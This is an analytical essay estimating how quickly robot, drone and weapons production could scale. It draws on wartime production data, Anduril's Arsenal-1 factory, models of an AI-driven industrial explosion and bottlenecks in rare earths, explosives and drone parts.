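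One way to estimate how quickly robot production could grow is to measure how much faster production grew after past shocks, such as the Second World War, and apply the same acceleration to robots. Another is to count the factories, workers and parts that a given number of robots would require.

Both methods assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. The estimates therefore leave out help from superintelligent AI, and mostly leave out robots that build other robots. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Epoch AI has since called for engineering estimates that do assume abundant AI labour. The robot report is more useful as a baseline for what today's methods could do with unlimited orders.

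### Growth after past shocks

The table shows Denain and Rivière's estimates of current production.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |

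The trend in humanoid robot output is the least reliable. Output started from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

The next table shows the factor by which output grew each year, before and after each shock. A factor of 1.25 means growth of 25% a year. The last column divides the factor after the shock by the factor before it.

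| Product | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| FPV drones, worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

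Denain and Rivière settle on an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, which excludes the highest case, synthetic rubber, and the lowest, drones. They suppose that the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. An acceleration of 1.4 raises annual growth to 3.5-fold, which multiplies output by 44 over three years, to about 9 million humanoids a year. An acceleration of 2.2 gives about 34 million. They round the range to 10–30 million.

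But even without a shock, output would grow 16-fold over those three years if the nine-month doubling time continued. Much of the forecast therefore comes from a trend that began with a few hundred robots, and only part from the historical cases.

The figure for FPV drones looks much too low. Growth of 1.32 times a year means doubling every two and a half years, but deliveries to Ukraine's armed forces grew almost two and a half times in 2025. The most likely explanation is that the row counts drones of every kind. The 33-month doubling time for all drones is equivalent to growth of 1.29 times a year, which is almost the same. It also implies that the world made about 7.5 million drones in 2022, when Ukraine made a few thousand FPVs. Adding several million military drones to a market that size roughly doubles the total in three years, even though FPV output grew hundreds of times. So 1.32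 is a poor guide to how fast military drone production can grow.

The figure of 1.7 for shells may be too high. American output of 155 mm shells grew by a factor of only about 1.26 a year between the invasion and March 2026, so the 1.7 must depend heavily on European numbers, some of which may be for capacity rather than deliveries.

### Building or refitting a factory

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is achievable in China if money is not a constraint, though ten to twelve is more common. Equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more.

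Western manufacturers could save time by refitting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford converted a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Nobody has yet converted a large car plant to make humanoid robots, and Ford's conversion is an encouraging but partial guide because the company was still making vehicles, with a workforce and suppliers that knew how.

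Benjamin Todd's earlier estimate, *How quickly could robots scale up*, relied on converting car plants and compared cars with robots by weight. A reader objected that people would still want cars, so not every plant would convert, and that a robot has more motors and joints than a car. Both objections seem right, and they would make conversion slower or smaller than the floor space suggests.

All of these times end when production starts. Reaching full output takes longer, as it did at Ford's wartime bomber plant at Willow Run.

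### What would ten million humanoids a year require?

Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a factory of 70,000 square feet that belongs to the American company Agility Robotics. Its target is 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will really manage about 60% of that, or 6,000, which is roughly 0.09 robots a year for each square foot. Car factories manage about 0.1 vehicles, so the figure is believable for a mature plant. The floor space for 10 million robots a year is then:

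10,000,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

This equals about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. At 2,000 construction workers each, building them all at once would take 40,000 people.

However, RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year, far below its target. Even at 500, the same calculation gives 1.4 billion square feet, or more than 250 Texas-sized plants. The estimate of 20 plants therefore depends on an output per square foot that no humanoid factory has reached.

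The number of factory workers needed is also uncertain. Denain and Rivière expect 40,000 to 120,000, based on battery and car plants. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. Large plants would surely use labour more efficiently than a small early one, but training anywhere near 800,000 people would be much harder than training 120,000.

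### The limit from precision gears

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. To lift a heavy limb, a robot needs a reducer, a compact set of gears that trades speed for force. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers, at the hips, knees, elbows, wrists and other joints.

The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's calculation uses six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and 2 million cycloidal ones. Either supply is enough for only 500,000 humanoids:

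3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000

That is still about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, so reducers aren't limiting production yet. But the calculation is based on robots getting the entire world supply, and other industries will keep buying reducers. More dexterous robots would also lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus design has roughly 50 actuators (motor units that move a joint) in each hand, and if other makers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers. Warehouse work doesn't require such hands, though, and better software has let some robots do precise work with simple grippers.

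Manufacturers can expand reducer output without the clean rooms that chipmaking requires. Their current plans would double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, but making 10 million humanoids would require a 20-fold increase. Denain and Rivière call an increase of 10 to 30 times plausible after a demand shock, but this is a judgement about how aggressively Chinese suppliers would expand, and no factory plans yet support it. Torque sensors, which measure the force at a joint, would also be in short supply at that scale, since current output is enough for only 1.25 million humanoids.

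The table compares the two methods by annual production rate, in millions, at the end of 2030, three years after the shock.

| | From past shocks | Clearly achievable, from factories and parts | More ambitious, from factories and parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 | 1.5–3 | 5–10 |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 | 2–5 | 8–15 |
| Drones | 150–600 | 100–200 | 300–500 |

The second method gives lower numbers for humanoids mainly because manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth instead of three. This method is the better guide for the first few years because past growth rates can't show which part will run out. The two methods agree more closely on drones, which manufacturers can assemble before they build large factories.

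### Arsenal-1

Anduril's Arsenal-1 in Ohio is a good test of how quickly an American company can open a new weapons factory. Its first product is the Fury, an uncrewed jet that will fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters as part of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.

| Date | Event | Time from the choice of site |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anduril announced the factory, without a location | 5 months before |
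| January 2025 | Anduril announced the Ohio site | – |
| Summer 2025 | Builders broke ground on the second building | about 6 months |
| March 2026 | Workers began building a Fury in the first building | 14 months |
| 27 July 2026 | The first Ohio-built Fury left the line | 18 months |

Anduril started production about four months ahead of its planned date of July 2026. It advertised this with the line "557 days ago, Arsenal-1 didn't exist", according to Quwa's *Anduril Rolls First Ohio-Built FQ-44A Fury Off the Arsenal-1 Line* (2026).

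Anduril had a head start, however, because it was taking over an existing building. Its chief strategy officer said in January 2025 that this was why the company could meet the July 2026 date, according to Breaking Defense's *Anduril picks Columbus for new ‘Arsenal’ factory* (2025). The developer, CT Realty, was due to finish the building in 2025, according to Bisnow. A county commissioner said local officials had spent 20 years preparing sites like it.

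The second building is a better measure of how long it takes to build from bare ground. WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) noted that it was still a shell when the first Fury left the line, about a year after groundbreaking. That is consistent with Epoch's estimate that a new Western factory takes two years or more.

Anduril had also already built several Furies elsewhere, and about 30 workers trained in California before they started the Ohio line. The design is unusually easy to make. Anduril chose aluminium over titanium and avoided castings and forgings where it could. The aircraft uses a business-jet engine, and 94% of its components are commercially available, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026).

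Anduril's production line for the Fury aircraft has almost no robots. John Malone, who runs Fury production, used to work at Tesla, where he saw the company try to automate everything when it introduced the Model 3. The automation put the production increase at risk, and Tesla ended up building cars in a tent in the car park. Malone told Breaking Defense that early production normally shows which jobs are worth automating (*As Fury production starts, Anduril pledging a different production approach at Arsenal-1*, 2026). Painting and moving the aircraft between stations are likely candidates.

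This is evidence against adding robots early, at least with today's machines, which often need special tooling and are hard to change once installed. These problems would be smaller for a robot that could use a technician's existing tools.

### How many aircraft is it making?

The Fury line has 22 workstations. On one shift, each aircraft moves to the next station every five working days, so the line can finish about 50 a year. The widely quoted figure of 150 a year is the line's capacity with three shifts, not its actual production rate. Anduril refused to give the initial rate in March, and there is still no public count of finished aircraft.

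By October the plant had more than 300 employees, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). In March the company had expected 250 by the end of the year. It plans to have about 4,000 by 2035.

The Air Force wants at least 500 of these aircraft in service by 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026). General Atomics makes the other model and has brought in a Boeing subsidiary to help expand production (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, 2026). If each company supplied half, Anduril would need to build 250, which would take until the middle of 2031 at 50 a year from July 2026. One shift might just be enough, if the line is actually running at that rate and the Air Force has time to turn the last aircraft into working units.

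### A finished building and an acceptable product

Arsenal-1 took 14 months to start production and only another four to produce an aircraft. The shell plants at Unterlüß and Mesquite opened about as quickly and then struggled to deliver.

The difference probably comes more from the manufacturing process than from the buildings. Anduril moved a process that already worked, while Mesquite tried to adapt old machinery to a newer shell. A new AI-generated design would be closer to Mesquite's case, because nobody would have made the weapon before. Anduril's rollout doesn't prove that the line can produce acceptable aircraft week after week.

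Arsenal-2, Anduril's second plant, will be a harder test. In October 2026 Anduril announced a $3.7 billion investment in the plant, which will make components for Virginia-class submarines, according to Seapower Magazine's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America’s Submarine Industrial Base* (2026). American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes a highly automated plant on a former industrial site. Anduril will therefore automate from the start, which it avoided with the Fury, and submarine parts leave much less room for error.

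### Which delays could AI planning reduce?

Anduril spent a year looking for a site, and construction then depended on state and local approvals, according to Expansion Solutions. AI could compare hundreds of sites in a day and prepare permit applications with fewer mistakes. Officials would still have to review the applications and hold any required hearings, so the time saved depends partly on whether governments change their procedures.

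Layout and tooling are more promising uses for AI. Anduril developed three versions of the cart that carries the Fury between stations, and each new version took about eight weeks to build. An AI system that got the cart right the first time might have saved about four months of work on it, but the factory would have opened sooner only if the cart was holding up the line. AI could also schedule builders and deliveries so that crews don't wait for each other.

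AI might help most with finding faults, which can hold up a plant for years after the building is finished. When Anduril's workers had trouble applying an adhesive correctly, the company decided to stop using it. As with the M1147 tank round, AI might have found the cause sooner, but not replaced the physical tests.

Physical processes cause some of the delay. Concrete has to harden, adhesives and coatings have to cure, and suppliers have to build presses and test equipment before they can ship them. Factories also need a power connection, which may require a transformer. Better software can't supply the transformer, but it can help managers order one earlier.

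These jobs run in parallel, which limits the benefit of speeding up any one of them. Suppose a building takes 12 months, its machines 15 and its power connection 18. If AI planning cut the building time to six months, the factory would still take 18 months to open. Ordering the power connection three months earlier would let the factory open three months sooner, even if none of the work went faster.

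Anduril saved more time by starting before it had an order. Its co-founder Palmer Luckey told Axios that weapons might otherwise take three years to deliver, by which time a war could have begun (*Anduril's Ohio weapons plant goes live "in a matter of weeks"*, 2026). The Air Force didn't order the Fury into production until 17 June 2026, nearly three months after the Ohio line started. If Anduril had waited for that order and then taken the same 18 months, the first Ohio-built aircraft would have appeared in December 2027. By starting early, Anduril risked about $1 billion on a contract it might not have won.

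## Could machines that build more machines remove the limit on output?

All the factories described so far need workers, and a government can't order more workers the way it orders more machines. *Self-replicating manufacturing* would remove that limit by using machines, factories and mines that can together produce more of themselves with little or no human labour. If this set doubles in a year and the new half is used immediately for the next doubling, physical output compounds very fast. Writers on AI call this an *industrial explosion*, and Aschenbrenner's "rapidly multiplying robot factories" are a version of it.

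The mathematician John von Neumann formalized the idea of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s. He described a machine with three main parts: a constructor that can build anything it has instructions for, a tape with the instructions for the whole machine, and a copier that gives each new machine its own tape. He showed that such a machine could reproduce in an abstract grid of cells, a model that leaves out mining and refining materials.

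In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group tried to design a physical version for the Moon. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would dig up lunar soil, refine it and make the parts for a second factory in about a year. One of the group's main concerns was *closure*, the share of its own parts that the factory could make. A factory with 95% closure still needs the other 5% shipped to it, and the group expected computer chips to come from Earth at first.

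On Earth, a whole network would have to copy itself. A robot with good hands can assemble another robot, but only if it has motors, gears and chips. The motors need copper and magnets, the gears need steel and grinding machines, and all of the plants need electricity. Today's economy already reproduces itself in this way, with people doing much of the work, and takes decades to double. (The sceptic in Nautilus who asked about mining for Aschenbrenner's robot factories was asking about closure.)

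No self-replicating network of machines exists as of late 2026. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. That is changing, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, describes robots that can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. But the world made only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Anduril's new production line in Ohio has almost no robots.

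### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought expect the explosion to happen in three stages.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour. AI that can do any office job but has no good robots yet can still direct human workers. It might watch a new welder through a camera and correct each mistake, or plan a factory's day so that nobody waits for parts. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the best manual workers are two to six times as productive as average ones. They add the gains from better-run firms and from office workers who move into physical jobs, and arrive at roughly ten times today's physical output "within a few years". They acknowledge that each part of this estimate is uncertain.

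A tenfold gain looks too high for work in which machine speed limits output, since a well-instructed worker can't speed up a forge press. Binder's data on plant hours imply that American industry would only about double its output if it ran all of its existing machines every hour of the week. The rest of the tenfold gain would have to come from new machines or from faster ways of using the old ones. Gains could be much larger where manual work and judgement limit output, as on the Conventional Prompt Strike line. A single industry can also grow tenfold. American aircraft output rose about sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944, but the industry's workforce grew about twentyfold, and no country can expand the workforce of its whole economy that much.

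In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including building more robots and the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, with current physical technology and abundant AI labour.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things from the bottom up. Smaller things can generally reproduce faster. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit fly populations in days and rat populations in about six weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles weekly. These organisms show that fast copying is physically possible. But they only make copies of themselves, while an industrial system also has to make products such as turbines and trucks. Nobody has a design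 for a machine that can both copy itself that fast and make such products.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. They guess that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total and the three after that would take nine months.

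There is little evidence for that guess because nobody has good data on how robot costs fall. Wartime records suggest a slower acceleration. If total cost falls by 7% with each doubling of output, as it did for the military products that Lafond and colleagues studied, output must double between nine and ten times to halve the cost. AI systems doing research on robots might beat that rate, but the improvement would come from the research rather than from production experience.

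### From payback time to doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar's first estimate for robot factories compares two numbers. American manufacturers own about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, and they add about $2.6 trillion of value a year, which is what they earn from sales after paying for materials and other purchased inputs. A large part of that now goes to wages. If machines did all the work, the owners could spend all of it on new buildings and equipment. The *payback time*, which is how long a machine or factory needs to produce output worth its own cost, would then be:

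5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

(The essay prints the first amount as "$5.4bn" and turns the ratio upside down. Official data leave no doubt about the units. Manufacturers spent $124 billion on new structures in 2022 alone, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* (2026). FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts all private nonresidential capital at $33.7 trillion in that year, so $5.4 trillion would be a believable 16%.)

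If the owners saved up for 2.1 years and then bought a second set of factories, their capital would double in 2.1 years. They can do better than that, because a machine finished in January can help to build the next one in February. With continuous reinvestment, capital grows at a rate of 1/P, where P is the payback time, and therefore:

doubling time = P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × P

Without wear or delay, a payback time of 2.1 years gives a doubling time of about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, doubling takes about 22 months. If nothing wears out but each new machine takes a year to come into use, doubling takes about two years.

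A single machine's payback time can greatly overstate how fast machines could multiply. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour. By the formula above, robots would double every month. But six weeks is only the time the robot takes to save its price in wages. Making a second robot requires a share of a steel mill, a motor factory and a power station, which take much longer to produce output worth what they cost.

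Davidson and Hadshar's $5.4 trillion figure has a milder form of the same problem. It leaves out everything mines, power stations and building firms own, and manufacturing can't keep doubling unless those industries grow too.

### Binder's model

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder tries to count the whole supply chain using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

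Binder combines the 2017 tables for the United States with data on the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He assumes that robots and AI do all the work, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then asks how fast all 398 industries can grow together. Von Neumann had also worked out how to calculate this, in an economics paper unrelated to self-copying machines.

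In its simplest form, the condition for balanced growth is:

(I − A)x = (g + d)Bx

Here x is a list of what each industry produces in a year, and I is the identity matrix, so Ix is x. A holds the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, such as the ore and coal used to make steel. B holds the machines and buildings that each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. g is the growth rate, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. The left side is what remains after the industries have supplied each other, and the right side is the new capital they need to replace what wears out and grow at rate g.

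(Binder's own version has a separate matrix D for wear, because trucks don't last as long as buildings: (I − A − D)x = gBx. The two versions agree only if all capital wears out at the same rate.)

Take an economy with two industries. One makes $100 billion of machines a year, and the other makes $50 billion of materials. The machine makers use up $40 billion of the materials, and the materials firms use up the other $10 billion. Every dollar of yearly machine output requires $1 of machines, and every dollar of yearly materials output requires $2. The economy therefore needs a stock of machines worth:

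(1 × 100) + (2 × 50) = $200 billion

The economy makes $100 billion of new machines a year, equal to half its stock, so the growth rate g plus the depreciation rate d is 0.5. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, g is 0.4 and the economy doubles in about 21 months.

The machine industry could double in about nine months if somebody else supplied the materials, because it owns $100 billion of machines and makes the same amount every year. The materials industry slows growth because it needs more capital for each dollar of output. If it needed $4 of machines per dollar of output, perhaps because the good ore had run out, the economy would take three years to double.

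### How fast does the whole network double?

The table gives the doubling times, in months, that follow from Binder's growth rates. Each row adds an obstacle and keeps those from the rows above.

| | Plants keep their present hours | Plants run day and night, with stops for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The economy must build robots and computers to replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
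| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume roughly half of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would end up somewhere between the last two columns, which is why he speaks of doubling in roughly a year. Data from other rich countries give similar results. Across 16 of them the average is about 16 months with free labour, and Germany is the slowest at about 22. (Binder leaves out Britain, where the capital figures look unreliable, and Ireland, where multinational companies shift profits in and inflate measured output.)

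In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%. Robots would make up only 1.4%, which fits the point that robots are a small part of what has to be copied.

The United States couldn't grow at these rates from the start because it makes far too little machinery. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the quickest route from the present mix of industries to the fastest-growing one, without letting anyone's consumption fall. On that route, machinery and metals output doubles within months. Energy output grows much more slowly, because power stations need a lot of capital and the country already produces a lot of energy, which leaves less slack to redirect. Binder treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy because everything else needs energy.

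The next table shows how many years energy output takes to double and to quadruple after full automation. Plants run day and night, and the savings rate is the largest share of output the economy can invest.

| Average delay before new capital is usable | Two times, 50% saved | Four times, 50% saved | Two times, 30% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Six months | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
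| One year | 5.8 | 8.4 | 6.7 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. By then there are over 20 million robots in the model, roughly in line with the more ambitious output that Denain and Rivière thought possible based on counting factories and parts.

These times are optimistic because they start only when machines can do every job in the supply chain, and because they assume that somebody directs all investment perfectly from the first day. They are pessimistic because they assume that nobody invents anything, which would be very odd in a world with abundant AI researchers.

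A country could also make more of one kind of weapon before its total output doubles, for example by putting the first new machine tools and extra steel into missile plants. But energy output that doubles in four or five years isn't a reason to expect a huge arsenal in the first two years.

The number of people who invest at the beginning has a fairly small effect on how soon total output doubles. In a simpler version of the model, output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into an automated sector each year, and in about 12 years if they put in 0.1%.

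### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists expect AI to add much less to growth than this, partly because production is limited by its scarcest input. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy of "weak links", in which every task is essential. Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks limit it. A missile factory with unlimited assembly robots and one qualified inspector can deliver only the missiles that the inspector approves.

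Binder's first answer is that many of the usual examples don't matter for physical output. Babysitters and singers may remain human and become expensive, but a steel mill doesn't need either. This seems right, and it removes most of the service economy from the argument.

Binder's second answer is that production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of people, even if people must still do one task in 20. The 19 workers out of 20 whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining work. At one doubling a year, 20-fold growth takes over four years, and he expects AI to have automated the last tasks by then.

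That works well for tasks most people can learn quickly, but much less well for specialist work. If the remaining task takes a year to learn, as building Conventional Prompt Strike missiles does, a plant that doubles every year must always have as many trainees as qualified workers, and somebody has to teach them. AI tutors would help, though people would still need to practise on real machines. The answer also doesn't address bottlenecks other than labour, such as a test range that is already booked.

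### Averages from 2017

Binder's tables describe how the average American plant worked in 2017. He has a good answer to the objection that these data are old. He argues that they make his estimate conservative, because those plants suited human workers at human wages, and a robot economy would use better methods.

It is a weaker answer to the objection that the tables' figures are averages. The tables cover 398 industries, but their capital figures come from only about 70 broader groups, so a specialised plant is assumed to have the average capital needs of its group. These broad groups can hide the need for a single scarce machine or chemical. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, although its factories use many imported parts. Spending more on an industry's average mix of inputs won't produce a part that only one foreign supplier knows how to make.

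Computer chips are the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. Replying to commenters as djbinder, he argued that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that it could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry. He accepted that he might be missing a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector. Someone who has spent more than three years installing AI in chip factories is much less hopeful in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, which suggests that AGI would speed up growth in output by only 20% to 30%. For the most advanced chips, this means growth of 17% to 18% a year instead of 14%, and a doubling time of more than four years. The author calls this a guess. It concerns AGI's effect over the next two or three years, so it suggests a slower start but doesn't refute a calculation about a fully automated economy.

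Binder understates how much costs matter here. He writes in the August article that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly, but in his own calculations it raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants keep their present hours. He bases the computing power needed to replace a worker on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. He told commenters that AI systems needing 1,000 times more computing power could slow growth considerably, though he expects costs would soon fall.

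### Delay and regulation

Binder estimates that an automated economy whose plants ran day and night would double in about 17 months, even if new buildings stood unused for an average of two years. So construction delays alone can't prevent an industrial explosion.

Delays in bringing new capital into use can postpone growth in output. If the average delay is one year instead of six months, and half of output is saved, the first doubling takes almost six years. The model also treats capital as fully productive once the delay is over, but Willow Run reached full output long after it opened, and Mesquite opened without a working process. AI might well get a new plant working sooner, but the input-output tables can't show by how much.

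Governments could also forbid or restrict automated factories. Binder accepts that regulation would slow expansion, but thinks competition would make a permanent ban very hard to keep. If one American state banned the robots, they would go to a neighbouring state, and if the United States gave them up and China didn't, China would end up with a vastly larger industrial base. Forethought, which interviewed him in July 2026, summarises his view as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation.

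The competition argument refutes the idea that everyone will abstain forever, but it is little help in predicting how fast any particular country will move. Planning officials can delay a power line for years even if nobody decides to ban robots. Binder similarly dismisses the time that firms need to adopt a new technology, calling a few years "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That might be fair for a historian, but not for someone assessing a military rivalry, because Aschenbrenner's whole case depends on a lead of one to three years.

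A reader who reposted the same interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair description of the calculation, and Binder partly agrees. He writes that people who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

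### From general machinery to certified weapons

Binder also expects a country with a fully automated economy to build more weapons of every type than its rivals. His model can't support that by itself, because it calculates only how fast machines, metals and buildings can multiply, not how fast they can be turned into weapons that an army has tested and accepted. The Mesquite shell plant and the M1147 tank round were both delayed at that later stage.

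More industrial output would still fix part of this problem. Testing is slow partly because test missiles are scarce. If Lockheed could build 100 Conventional Prompt Strike missiles a year, the 45 shots in the reliability example would take less than six months of output instead of about seven years. The army could also build more test ranges. General-purpose robots might make it easier to switch designs, since they could move from one product to another with new instructions and a few new tools. It would still take time to find a fault, change the design and fly it again, and then to train the people who will use it.

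Making missiles instead of machine tools also slows growth, because only the machine tools can be used to make more machines. Suppose the government of the two-industry economy takes a fifth of machine output for weapons, starting with $20 billion of the $100 billion produced each year. The growth rate falls from 40% to 30%, and after five years the country has about $230 billion of weapons. If it instead builds only machines for four years, then puts all output into weapons except what is needed to replace worn-out machines, it has about $400 billion of weapons by the end of the fifth year.

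The second plan produces more, but leaves the country with no new weapons for four years. It also depends on machine factories being able to switch to making weapons immediately. If tooling and qualification take a year, the country will still have no new weapons at the end of the fifth year, unless it has already tested its designs and kept a small production line running.

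## Which minerals, explosives and parts could hold production back?

Binder doesn't expect shortages of raw materials to stop an automated economy from growing, because mining is only about 1% of output and minerals could become much more expensive without slowing growth by much. Yet the International Energy Agency reports that some car factories had to cut production or close temporarily in 2025 after China restricted exports of rare earths, which are a tiny part of a car's cost (Electric Energy Online, 2026). Weapons makers depend on many such inputs. The hardest to replace are usually refined metals, chemicals or small parts that only a few plants produce.

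### Rare earths and gallium

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Two of them, neodymium and praseodymium (NdPr), go into the strongest permanent magnets, along with iron and boron. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium keep these magnets working when they get hot, though designers often choose samarium-cobalt magnets for the parts that get hottest. A guided missile needs magnets in the small motors that turn its fins.

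Turning ore into a magnet takes several steps. A mine crushes the ore and concentrates it. A refinery dissolves the concentrate in acid and mixes it with a solvent that picks up one metal slightly more readily than another. The difference is so small that the refinery has to repeat the mixing many times, sometimes hundreds. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal and then into alloy powder, which a magnet maker presses, heats and cuts to shape.

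China's share of the rare-earth magnet supply chain grows at each stage from mining to magnet-making. In 2024 it mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the magnets, according to IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. Other countries mined 40% but refined only 9%, so they had to send much of their ore to China. China made only about half of the world's magnets in 2005, so geology doesn't explain its current dominance.

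The bottleneck for NdPr is now magnet-making, at least in the United States, while for dysprosium, terbium and samarium it is refining. A small amount of refining has moved out of China, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026). Pitts, writing about the IEA's latest outlook, reports that planned refineries outside China would provide only two-thirds of the output needed by 2035.

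Gallium, which is used in the chips of modern military radars, is a more extreme case. Refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium, can recover gallium as a by-product. China produces nearly all of the world's gallium because its refineries installed the equipment to recover it. Other countries also have alumina refineries, so they could add gallium production without opening new mines.

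### TNT, nitrocellulose and ammonium perchlorate

A shell needs two kinds of *energetics*, a term that covers explosives, propellants and the chemicals used to make them. A propellant charge pushes the shell out of the gun, and an explosive such as TNT bursts its steel body.

The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and has imported it ever since. Its main supplier is now the Polish company Nitro-Chem, which agreed in 2025 to provide 18,000 tonnes for American 155 mm shells between 2027 and 2029, or about 6,000 tonnes a year. The M795 shell holds about 11 kg of TNT, so that would fill about 45,000 shells a month. This would cover the Army's output in March 2026, but less than half of its goal of 100,000 a month. The main ingredients, toluene and nitric acid, are ordinary industrial chemicals, so the bottleneck is the capacity of TNT plants.

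Propellant charges contain nitrocellulose, which manufacturers make by treating cotton or wood fibres with acid. The cotton is usually linters, the short fibres left on the seed. Rheinmetall's chief executive said in 2024 that Europe got more than 70% of its linters from China. Wood pulp can replace linters, although the army then has to check that the new propellant burns at the right speed. The acid plants and propellant factories are harder to replace. The US military depends on a single nitrocellulose plant, at Radford in Virginia.

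Most modern tactical missiles use solid rocket motors. Workers mix ammonium perchlorate, which supplies the oxygen, with aluminium powder and a rubbery binder, pour the mixture into a casing and leave it to harden. Ammonium perchlorate makes up about 70% of the mixture, and one plant in Utah has long been the only large American source.

The quantity of ammonium perchlorate probably won't limit production. The two boosters for a single Space Shuttle launch contained about 700 tonnes of it, more than it would take to build 2,000 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the Pentagon's annual target. The bigger dangers are an accident at the Utah plant and a shortage of finished motors. Loidolt notes that the motor industry has consolidated over decades, leaving many missiles dependent on the same few suppliers. If one supplier has trouble, every production line that needs its motors stops.

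After a 1982 mobilisation exercise called Proud Saber 83, the Pentagon concluded that a six-month surge would barely increase output. The reasons were long lead times for parts, too little specialised equipment, and critical parts that only one subcontractor made.

### Cells, motors and electronics for small drones

China makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and over 90% of the processed graphite that goes into them. It also dominates the production of cheap drone motors, cameras and circuit boards. The supply of chips is less concentrated. Many flight computers use a processor from the European company STMicroelectronics, even when a Chinese factory makes the finished board.

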